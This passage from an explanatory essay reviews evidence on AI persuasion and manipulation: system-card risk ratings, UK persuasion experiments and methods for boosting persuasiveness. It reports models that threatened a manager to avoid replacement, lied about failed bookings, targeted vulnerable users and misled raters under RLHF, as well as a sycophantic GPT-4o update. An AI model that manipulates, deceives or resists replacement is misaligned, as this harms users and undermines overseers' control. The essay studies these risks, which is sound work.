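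OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) allows a more direct comparison because it rates the model's risk in four categories. Before any safeguards, the company's advisory group recommended "borderline medium" for persuasion and "low" for cybersecurity, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for model autonomy. A model's overall rating was its highest category rating, so persuasion alone made GPT-4o a medium-risk model. If the rating had been above medium, OpenAI could not have released the model until safeguards lowered it.

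The results behind the persuasion rating were less dramatic than its top ranking suggests. OpenAI compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations on political topics with articles by professional writers. Overall, the model was no more persuasive than the professionals, but it beat them in 3 of 12 comparisons, which put it marginally past a threshold OpenAI had set in advance.

GPT-4o's voice was less persuasive, and OpenAI rated its risk low. More than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race heard a recording or had a conversation, then said which party they preferred. GPT-4o's recordings had 78% of the effect of human ones, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later, the effects were 0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for recordings, both close to zero.

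OpenAI tested GPT-4o's cybersecurity skills on 172 exercises from hacking competitions, in which the player has to find hidden text in a deliberately vulnerable system. With ten attempts at each exercise, GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school exercises, none of the university ones and 1% of the professional ones. It often began with a sensible strategy but didn't switch to another when it failed.

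GPT-4o's results on the autonomy tests were more lopsided. It could solve 95% of the coding questions from OpenAI's research interviews if it had 100 attempts at each, but it never completed a replication task in 100 trials. It managed some of the steps, such as logging in to a rented computer, but could not reliably chain its skills together.

In the biological tests, OpenAI had experts and novices answer questions about making a biological threat, some with the internet and others with GPT-4o or a version that never refused. On a separate set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-4o answered each question ten times, and its most common answer was right 69% of the time. OpenAI rated the category low despite this respectable score, so a low rating did not mean the model knew little.

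Apollo Research, a safety organisation whose findings appear in the same document, tested how well GPT-4o understood other minds. The model was good at answering written questions about what people believe, but weak at tasks where it had to act on those beliefs, for example by maintaining someone's false impression. A model trained on text may therefore become good at understanding people long before it can carry out a sustained deception. The persuasion tests would not have exposed that weakness because they asked for only one article or one conversation.

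### How the official lists changed

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, when it adopted a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which severe risks it tests for. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the first under the new version, lists three tracked categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it meets several criteria, including that the harm is severe and is either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse.

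This has some logic. A population that slowly comes to believe false things can in principle change its mind, and the developer has time to notice, whereas deaths from a pathogen are permanent. But the reasoning doesn't fit the AI-box worry well, because a guard could release a dangerous system after one conversation, and the release would be immediate and might be impossible to undo. Rules for users don't help in that case either, because the model would be the one breaking them.

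Other critics object that the whole list is too narrow. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compares the list with a repository of AI risks compiled at MIT and finds that it gives low priority to testing 21 of the repository's 24 categories.

Google eventually moved in the opposite direction. It tested persuasion in 2023 but left it out of the critical capability levels for Gemini 2.5, the thresholds at which it thinks a model could cause severe harm. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations.

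The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. This risk covers models that distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. A model with a small effect on each person can fit that description if it reaches enough people.

The three bodies disagree mainly about which harms belong on such a list. OpenAI removed persuasion for reasons other than a drop in models' persuasiveness, and Google DeepMind added it without needing to see a sudden jump in ability. The lists are therefore poor evidence of which skill came first. The lists also affect what evidence exists, because a developer that stops tracking a risk has less reason to publish regular results on it.

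### Did hacking catch up?

In the same period, the abilities that had lagged behind were improving. OpenAI concluded in April 2025 that o3 and o4-mini did not reach its "high" threshold in any tracked category. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of Google's critical levels either, but its ability to help with cyberattacks had increased significantly, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on its safeguards. The model's average score on machine-learning research was below the human baseline, but in two cases its best attempts beat the best solutions by human experts.

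In 2023, GPT-4 did poorly at building exploits. During tests in 2026, models from several developers entered outside organisations' computer systems, apparently without having to persuade anyone. Even if AI models were once better at persuasion than at hacking, safety teams no longer have that reason to prepare for persuasion first and leave hacking until later.

The size of the lead is harder to determine because the tests use different scales. Researchers report persuasion as a shift in opinion, hacking as a share of exercises solved, and biological knowledge as a share of questions answered correctly. A 3-point shift in opinion cannot be ranked against solving 19% of high-school hacking exercises. OpenAI later added a persuasion test based on posts from Reddit's r/changemyview, which uses another scale by ranking a model's replies against human ones.

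Comparing models with people gives a rough common measure of different skills. GPT-3 wrote about as persuasively as a lay person but programmed worse than a beginner. GPT-4o roughly matched professional writers at persuasion but failed most hacking exercises meant for schoolchildren. By this measure, persuasion was clearly ahead from 2020 to 2024.

But the measure favours persuasion, because nearly every adult has practised it all their life and hardly any have practised hacking. A government that wants persuasive articles can already hire people to write them, so a model that writes equally well mostly makes them cheaper and more plentiful. A model that matches a professional hacker supplies a skill that few people have. Human-level persuasion may therefore arrive years before human-level hacking and still do less harm.

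If the comparison is about harm, each skill needs a threshold at which it becomes dangerous, and there is no agreed threshold for persuasion. OpenAI's "medium" level began at about the persuasiveness of professional political articles, which people read every day without catastrophic harm. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on judging what counts as a substantial change in a high-stakes situation. For hacking, by contrast, a tester can check whether the model got into the system. The AI-box game has an equally clear criterion, whether the guard opens the box, but developers' persuasion tests mostly measure opinions.

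How testers set up the task also matters. In a persuasion experiment, the researchers supply an audience that has agreed to read or listen, while a model usually fails a replication test unless it gets every step right. GPT-3 would probably have scored close to zero on persuasion if it had been required to find its own audience, win people's trust and get them to act. Hacking tests that rewarded a good explanation of a weakness in the code would have made GPT-4 look fairly capable in 2023.

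There is strong evidence that models could persuade people about as well as an ordinary writer early on. There is good evidence that persuasion came before hacking and running on their own, since models were closer to human level at persuasion than at either of these until about 2024. Persuasion was ahead of programming only briefly, it is doubtful that it was ahead of biological knowledge, and nobody has shown that it was the first of these abilities to become dangerous.

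| Date of test or report | Model | Persuasion | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPT-3 | 83% of the effect of real covert propaganda (Goldstein and colleagues) | Solves about 3 of 5,000 programming problems (Hendrycks and colleagues) |
| July 2021 | Codex | No test | Solves 28.8% of an easier set of programming problems (Chen and colleagues) |
| Late 2022 | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Level with lay writers on two policies (Bai and colleagues) | No test in the same study |
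| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Deceives one hired worker (ARC Evals); rivals propagandists in experts' opinion | Poor at building exploits, ineffective at replicating, some help with weapons research (*GPT-4 Technical Report*) |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Borderline medium risk (OpenAI) | Low risk in cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy (OpenAI) |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | No longer a tracked category | Below "high" in all three tracked categories (OpenAI) |
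| Mid-2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not among the four areas with critical levels | Below every critical level, with cyber ability rising (*Gemini 2.5*) |
| 2026 | Several developers' models | Apparently no part in the break-ins | Enter outside computer systems during tests |

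## The UK study of 19 models: which stage of training makes a model persuasive?

Language models could persuade people by the time of GPT-3, but that doesn't show which stage of training gave them the skill. If it comes from pretraining on human text, a model should be persuasive after only a little general-purpose post-training, and more persuasive with more pretraining. If it comes mostly from post-training, models with the same pretraining should differ widely in persuasiveness depending on how their developers post-trained them.

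The best evidence on which stage of training makes a model persuasive comes from three experiments by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published them in *Science* in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*.

### Nine minutes with a chatbot

The participants were British adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The three experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but some people joined more than one, so there were 42,357 different individuals.

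The researchers gave each participant a random political issue from a set of 707, with a balance of left-wing and right-wing positions. One issue was whether the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants answered three questions about the proposal on 0–100 scales and explained their view in writing. They then talked to one of 19 language models, instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and answered the same questions again. They could leave after two turns and still collect the same fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

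The control group chatted with a model about something non-political, such as cats, dogs or working from home.

A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved people 2.9 points more. A month later, the effect was 3.0 points for the message and 3.2 for the conversation, so the conversation's advantage had almost disappeared.

### More pretraining, same post-training

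To isolate the effect of pretraining, Hackenburg and colleagues took ten pretrained models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and gave them all the same post-training. This consisted of 100,000 ordinary chatbot conversations and was not meant to make the models persuasive. Comparing a small open model with ChatGPT would have been little help, because the two also differ in post-training.

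They measured a model's size by the amount of computation in its pretraining, which is roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A model counts as larger if it has more parameters (its internal connection strengths) or has trained on more tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Pretraining computation (smallest model = 1) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
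| Qwen | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen | 1.8 | 4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen | 4 | 8 | 3.1 |
| Qwen | 7 | 23 | 5.4 |
| Qwen | 14 | 47 | 4.9 |
| Llama | 8 | 100 | 5.2 |
| Qwen | 32 | 107 | 7.4 |
| Qwen | 72 | 180 | 6.3 |
| Llama | 70 | 875 | 8.0 |
| Llama | 405 | 5,063 | 8.7 |

Ten times as much pretraining added an average of 1.8 points to a model's persuasive effect. The smallest model's effect was barely distinguishable from zero, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen had more than 60% of the effect of the largest Llama.

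The trend disappeared among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, where ten times the computation added 0.3 points (uncertainty range −1.2 to 1.9). Differences in post-training are the likely reason. For example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen had an effect of 6.3 points after the researchers' generic post-training and 8.7 after Alibaba's own. GPT-4o had an effect of 8.6 points in its August 2024 version and 11.8 in its March 2025 version. In a direct comparison across all conditions, the newer version was 3.5 points ahead. The researchers treat the two versions as differing only in post-training, though OpenAI does not publish enough detail to confirm this.

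On the overall trend, a hundred times more pretraining would add only 3.2 points to a model's persuasive effect. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* sums this up as "post-training matters more than model scale". That is a fair description of how to make a large model more persuasive, but it is misleading about how the model became persuasive in the first place. The effect is 7.5 points higher for the largest model in the table than for the smallest, which is more than twice the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o.

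### When small models catch up

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found that small models can match large ones when people read only one message (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*). They tested 22 open models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two of the strongest models of early 2024. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American political issues. 25,982 Americans gave their opinion on an issue, most of them after reading one message from a model.

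The effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters therefore add

1.26 × ln 10 ≈ 2.9 points

whether the model grows from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion or from 100 billion to a trillion. Growing to a trillion takes a hundred times as many extra parameters for the same gain, so the returns diminish. The curve that fitted the data best flattens even sooner. On that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion.

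The 7-billion-parameter Qwen was not significantly less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo or Claude 3 Opus. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages used for comparison, which had already worked well in an earlier study.

To find out what the larger models did better, the researchers checked whether each message was in legible English, kept to the topic and argued for the right side. Models that averaged two or fewer of these three persuaded nobody, and models that averaged close to three did well. After the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer predicted persuasiveness, and neither did message length, readability, or the amount of emotional or moral language. The researchers did not assign the scores at random, so something else that improves with size could explain why the larger models were more persuasive.

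We would expect this from the argument from text prediction. A model that can write a coherent case for its assigned side already has most of the persuasiveness that a single message allows, and learning to write such a case doesn't take a vast amount of pretraining.

A pilot test with 2,325 people gives further support. The researchers took a pretrained Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and trained it on 10,000 generic examples of following instructions. The resulting model persuaded people about as well as the version Meta had put through its own elaborate post-training.

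But the experiment didn't measure pretraining by itself. Every model needed some post-training, because a purely pretrained model doesn't reliably write a persuasive message when asked. GPT-4 also wrote the answers in the 10,000 examples used for the main experiment, so the small models may have learned some of its way of arguing from them.

### Choosing the best of twelve replies

In the later *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models persuasive on purpose. One method was to train the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 conversations, selected because they had shifted people's views more than their background and starting views would predict. This added 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

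The other method used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies. It worked in three steps:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which a model had tried to change someone's mind. They cut each one off after every turn, so that a single conversation gave several partial ones, and paired these with how persuasive the whole conversation had turned out to be.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict that result from a partial conversation. It also learned to predict the person's next message and how they would rate the conversation, which made it less likely to memorise quirks of the data.
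3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

Suppose that one in ten of a model's replies is unusually persuasive. A single reply then has a 10% chance of being one of these, but the chance that a batch of 12 contains at least one is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

If the reward model can recognise a persuasive reply, it turns an occasional success into a regular one.

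This added 2.3 points to the Llama models' average effect of 7.3. The 8-billion-parameter Llama went from 5.9 to 9.0 points, a gain of 51%, which put it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Company models gained only 0.6 points on average. The researchers suspect that these models' replies vary less, which would give the reward model less to choose from.

In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". But the small model's parameters stayed the same, and a reward model, which was a version of GPT-4o, chose its replies. Anyone copying the method would need a good reward model as well as a small model.

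The small Llama wrote every reply that the reward model picked, so it could already write more persuasive messages than it usually did. It lacked a way to tell which ones would persuade people, and pretraining gives a model little reason to learn this.

### Facts work better than psychology

The researchers also varied the models' instructions. They told some models only to be as persuasive as possible and gave others one of seven strategies. Telling a model to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Storytelling made no difference. Two methods that persuasion researchers have developed did worse than the basic instruction. Appealing to the person's own moral values lowered the effect by 0.8 points, and deep canvassing, which means drawing out the person's views before arguing, lowered it by 1.5. People may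 respond better to these methods when a human uses them.

Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers put people's opinions and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included personal details, and gave the reward model information such as age, education and party. On average, these methods added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and none added as much as 1 point.

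Two smaller studies found no clear benefit from tailoring messages to individual readers. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write tailored messages, and their effects were statistically no different from those of generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, whereas the much larger UK study did.

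Even the models without personal data could read what participants wrote during the conversation and respond to it. The experiments measured what personal data adds to that, so they don't show that adapting to a person is useless.

To find out why some conditions were more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model made in a conversation. Across the instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among the company models.

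The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. In the third experiment, models told to emphasise that other people agreed made about 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as models with the basic instruction, but were slightly less persuasive. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. At 0.3 points each, those claims would explain about 0.35 points of its 2.3-point gain.

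### The cost in accuracy

The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search check 466,769 claims. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. However, most of what made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 to March 2025 version | Up 3.5 points | Down 12.5 points |
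| Instruction to use facts and evidence | Up 2.3 points on average | Down 16 points for the March 2025 GPT-4o, from 78% to 62% |
| Reward model (Llama) | Up 2.3 points | Down 2.2 points |
| Imitating successful conversations (Llama) | No significant change | Up 4.9 points |
| More pretraining, same post-training | Up 1.8 points for each tenfold increase | Up |

The last row is an exception, because more pretraining made models both more persuasive and more accurate. Persuasion therefore doesn't have to come at the expense of accuracy. The trade-off appeared when researchers pushed a model of a given size to be more persuasive.

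False claims could be the reason these models persuade, or a side effect. The researchers tested this by telling the largest Llama to make up information. It was no more persuasive than when told to use facts as usual, and if anything slightly less. But this is a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that, among conditions with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were not more persuasive. AISI suggests that a model pushed to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones.

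To estimate how persuasive the methods could be together, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of model, instructions, training and personalisation. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. People who had initially disagreed moved by 26.1 points. The models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. Many participants therefore encountered rational persuasion and misinformation in the same conversation, whether or not the false claims helped persuade them.

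### Seven models from four companies

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested newer models on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. The conversations were about lower college fees for illegal immigrants and a higher minimum wage. They measured the share of people who supported the chatbot's side, not an average shift on a 0–100 scale.

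In August, a conversation with a chatbot about immigration raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The video lasted no more than a minute, whereas the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, so the difference may be partly due to the extra time and attention.

Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive model in both experiments, and xAI's Grok was generally the least. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average effect of 18.7 points, GPT-5 15.6, Gemini 3 14.7 and Grok 4 11.8. These averages have large uncertainties, but the order was the same on both issues.

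Chen and colleagues attribute the models' success against campaign advertising to recent gains in general ability, since an earlier study with Claude 3.5 found no significant difference. Their own ranking fits that explanation poorly. Grok 4 was the weakest persuader, even though it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a difficult exam of expert knowledge when it came out. This suggests that how each company trains its models matters too, but the difference could come from the pretraining text as easily as from the post-training.

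The researchers also used the UK study's instruction to rely on facts and evidence. Overall it made no difference, because it had opposite effects on different models:

| Model (November 2025) | Plain instruction | Instruction to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Most of these differences are within the range of uncertainty. The drop for GPT-5 is more credible because GPT-4.1 had a similar drop in August, from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

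Chen and colleagues had a model rate the strategies used in 4,790 conversations. The use of sources and numbers had no relation to how far people changed their minds, while suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive relation. These results don't refute the UK finding about claims, because rating how prominent the evidence is differs from counting claims, and a chatbot may suggest calling a representative because the person has already been persuaded. But they weaken the case that claim density makes AI persuasive in general. It may have worked only for particular models in 2024 and 2025.

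### Two ways to read the results

On one reading, models learn to persuade during pretraining, and post-training makes the skill usable. Models with a few billion parameters can persuade people after generic post-training, and those with more pretraining persuade better. Training models to imitate thousands of successful conversations made them barely more persuasive, which would be surprising if they still had to learn how to persuade. Even the reward model only selected from replies the Llama models could already write.

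On the other reading, pretraining makes a model an ordinary persuader, and the methods people choose to apply afterwards make it a strong one. The same pretrained Qwen was about 40% more persuasive with its developer's post-training than with generic post-training. The best combinations of methods in the UK study had nearly twice the effect of the largest Llama with generic post-training.

Ordinary training on what users approve of might make a model more persuasive as a side effect. The biggest gain from post-training in the UK study came from OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI is not known to have aimed at persuasion. The reward model, which was aimed at persuasion, added only another 1.0 point to the updated version.

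The two readings together fit the evidence better than either does alone. Training on text prediction gave reason to expect models to persuade about as well as ordinary people, and small models do so in single messages. Most of the evidence for stronger persuasion involves post-training or special instructions.

It is less clear which text the skill comes from. Hinton attributes it to novels and Machiavelli, but if much of a model's persuasiveness comes from facts, encyclopedias and news reports may matter more. More pretraining gives a model more of every kind of text, so the UK study doesn't show which kind matters most.

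A better experiment would pretrain three copies of the same model. The first would get the full body of text. The second would get the same text without advertisements, sermons, opinion columns and other persuasive writing. The third would get the full text minus an equal amount of factual reference material. Each copy would then get the same generic post-training, with answers written by people, and would talk to participants both with and without a reward model.

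If models learn to persuade from persuasive writing, the copy trained without it should be less persuasive than the others, even when its messages are just as coherent. If using a reward model closes that gap, post-training can replace what the model would have learned from that writing. If the copy trained without reference material does worst, the skill depends more on knowing facts than on understanding people.

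The main difficulty would be removing the persuasive writing. A filter can find advertisements and sermons, but persuasion also appears in novels, emails and arguments about household chores.

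## Manipulation that nobody asked for: models trained on user approval

In most persuasion experiments, researchers tell the model to persuade. The models in the UK study were given a side to argue, and GPT-4's testers had set it up to pose as Mary Brown before it lied about its eyesight. A boxed AI would have no such instruction. To pose a threat to its guard, it would have to be able to manipulate people and tend to do so without being told to.

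A model's ability to manipulate people doesn't always match its tendency to try. Some models can write a case for a harmful view but refuse to, and a clumsy model could try tricks in every conversation and fool nobody. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured ability and tendency separately in Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. In every conversation, the model had a hidden goal of steering the person towards one side of a policy, financial or health question. In some conversations the researchers also told it to use particular manipulative techniques, and in others they told it not to deceive.

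The researchers counted the manipulative cues in the model's messages and compared participants' beliefs and actions, including commitments of money, with those of people who had only read information cards. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it succeeded.

In a 2025 test by Anthropic, models working inside a simulated company threatened a manager who planned to replace them, although nobody had told them to. But the researchers had written a scenario that gave the models a motive, damaging information and few other options, so the test is poor evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

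Ordinary training offers a less contrived way for the tendency to arise, because developers reward models for answers that people like.

### How approval can reward manipulation

Developers usually train models on people's ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Having people rate every answer would be too expensive, so developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings and use it to score the language model's new answers.

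Training on user approval rewards answers that look right to raters, whether or not they are true. This works well as long as raters can spot mistakes. When they can't, a wrong answer with a confident argument scores as well as a correct one, and probably better than an honest admission of doubt. If some of the model's answers happen to hide their errors or flatter the rater, and those score higher, the model will produce more of them, even without any intent to manipulate.

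Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and they study the case in which a model endorses a user's false belief. In their idealised version of RLHF, training changes the probability of each reply as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose that before training a model agrees with a user's false belief in 30% of its replies and corrects it in 70%. The reward model gives agreement a score of 1 and correction a score of 0. With β = 1, the share of replies that agree becomes

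0.3e ÷ (0.3e + 0.7) ≈ 54%

and with β = 2 it reaches 76%. If corrections had the higher score, the same training would make the model more honest. A model that never agreed with the false belief would not start, because multiplying zero by anything leaves zero. RLHF therefore amplifies a habit the model already has, and only if the reward favours it. When Shapira and colleagues measured real reward models, they found that many prompts met this condition.

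### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave small language models a reading task and a programming task. In the first, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. In the second, it had to solve problems from the collection that GPT-3 had done badly on.

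They then trained the models further with rewards. For reading, the rewards came from two models of human judgement, one specific to the task and one based on general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any solution that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgements. Training raised the share of answers they approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely changed the share that were correct. The raters had become worse at catching errors:

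| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before training, the reading models often made up irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterward, their invented evidence was more convincing and their arguments were consistent. The programs became harder to read, and incorrect ones passed all the tests that raters wrote.

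The reading results have not held up well. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found that the code cut each story to about a tenth of its length during training. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from what remained. The reward model received none of the story. Neither it nor the model being trained could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training could reward little except how an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment, the trained model picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

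They then reran the version with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer language model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while correctness fell. They did not repeat the human ratings or rerun the other two set-ups.

Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They argue that developers with limited computing power often shorten texts, and that real raters have no time to check a long source. The second defence is unconvincing because their own raters had the story for three minutes, while the reward model that stood in for raters was given none of it.

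The programming result is more reliable. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. Both tasks are best read as showing what happens when whoever gives the reward can't recognise a correct answer. That may be unusual in a well-run training programme today, but it should become more common as models take on work that people struggle to check.

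### Two users in a hundred

Carroll had earlier co-led a study of approval from a chatbot's users, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). This source of approval is riskier than paid raters because users usually reveal more about themselves to the model. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

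Nobody told the model to manipulate, but within a few rounds it was behaving badly in all four settings:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking system failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks.
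- In political conversations, it learned to agree with even extreme views.

At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour. The researchers then made most users in the therapy setting reward good advice and a small minority reward encouragement. Even when the minority was 2%, the model learned to identify those users and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else.

If 2 of 100 users reward encouragement and the other 98 reward good advice, a model that encourages everyone gets 2 thumbs-ups. One that gives everyone good advice gets 98, and one that can tell the users apart gets all 100. Training on user approval therefore favors the third model. Information about the user mattered here because it helped identify which users the model could manipulate, whereas in the UK study personal data made arguments only slightly more persuasive.

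Such selective behaviour is hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead.

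No real person took part, and the researchers designed the susceptible users to reward harm. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the targeting persisted when the researchers removed that hint. The study shows that a model trained this way can learn to find and exploit vulnerable users if they exist and give this kind of feedback. It did not measure how many real users do.

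Competition for an audience may have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. The models were asked to persuade people but also instructed to stay truthful, so only the deception was unrequested.

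### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that had been trained too heavily on user approval. It finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By OpenAI's count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

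OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". It gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

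OpenAI's checks before release failed for a related reason. The company used user approval both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the good results with users.

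The episode is good evidence that a leading developer can produce an ingratiating model by accident, as one would expect from the simulations. The cause is less certain, because OpenAI offered only an early assessment and did not publish a test of the thumbs-up reward by itself. There is no evidence from the episode that the model was pursuing a goal, and OpenAI did not report whether users' beliefs changed. The version of GPT-4o that was so persuasive in the UK study dates from March, before this update, so the update cannot explain that study's results.

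OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, despite a campaign to keep it by users who had come to depend on it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) links that backlash to sycophancy. The campaign is unsettling for anyone who worries about switching off a dangerous system, because people defended the model without any prompting from it. But OpenAI had removed the flattering update long before, and many users may have found GPT-4o useful or liked how it wrote. Their attachment does not show that it had manipulated them.

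### Where the flattery comes from

Studies from the autumn of 2026 suggest that much of models' sycophancy is present before they are trained on human preferences, although that training was a natural thing to blame after the GPT-4o episode.

Yang and colleagues tested three open models whose developers had released copies from successive stages of training. They measured how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure, sided with a user's opinions or was too validating in personal advice. Before preference training, the models had only learned to imitate example answers, but they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have afterward. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Straight after pretraining, when given two options, the models sided with the user's opinion in about 72% of the cases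 where they took a clear side.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 741 snapshots of 30 models in training. Most of the models yielded to users before post-training, which strengthened the tendency in some cases and weakened it in others.

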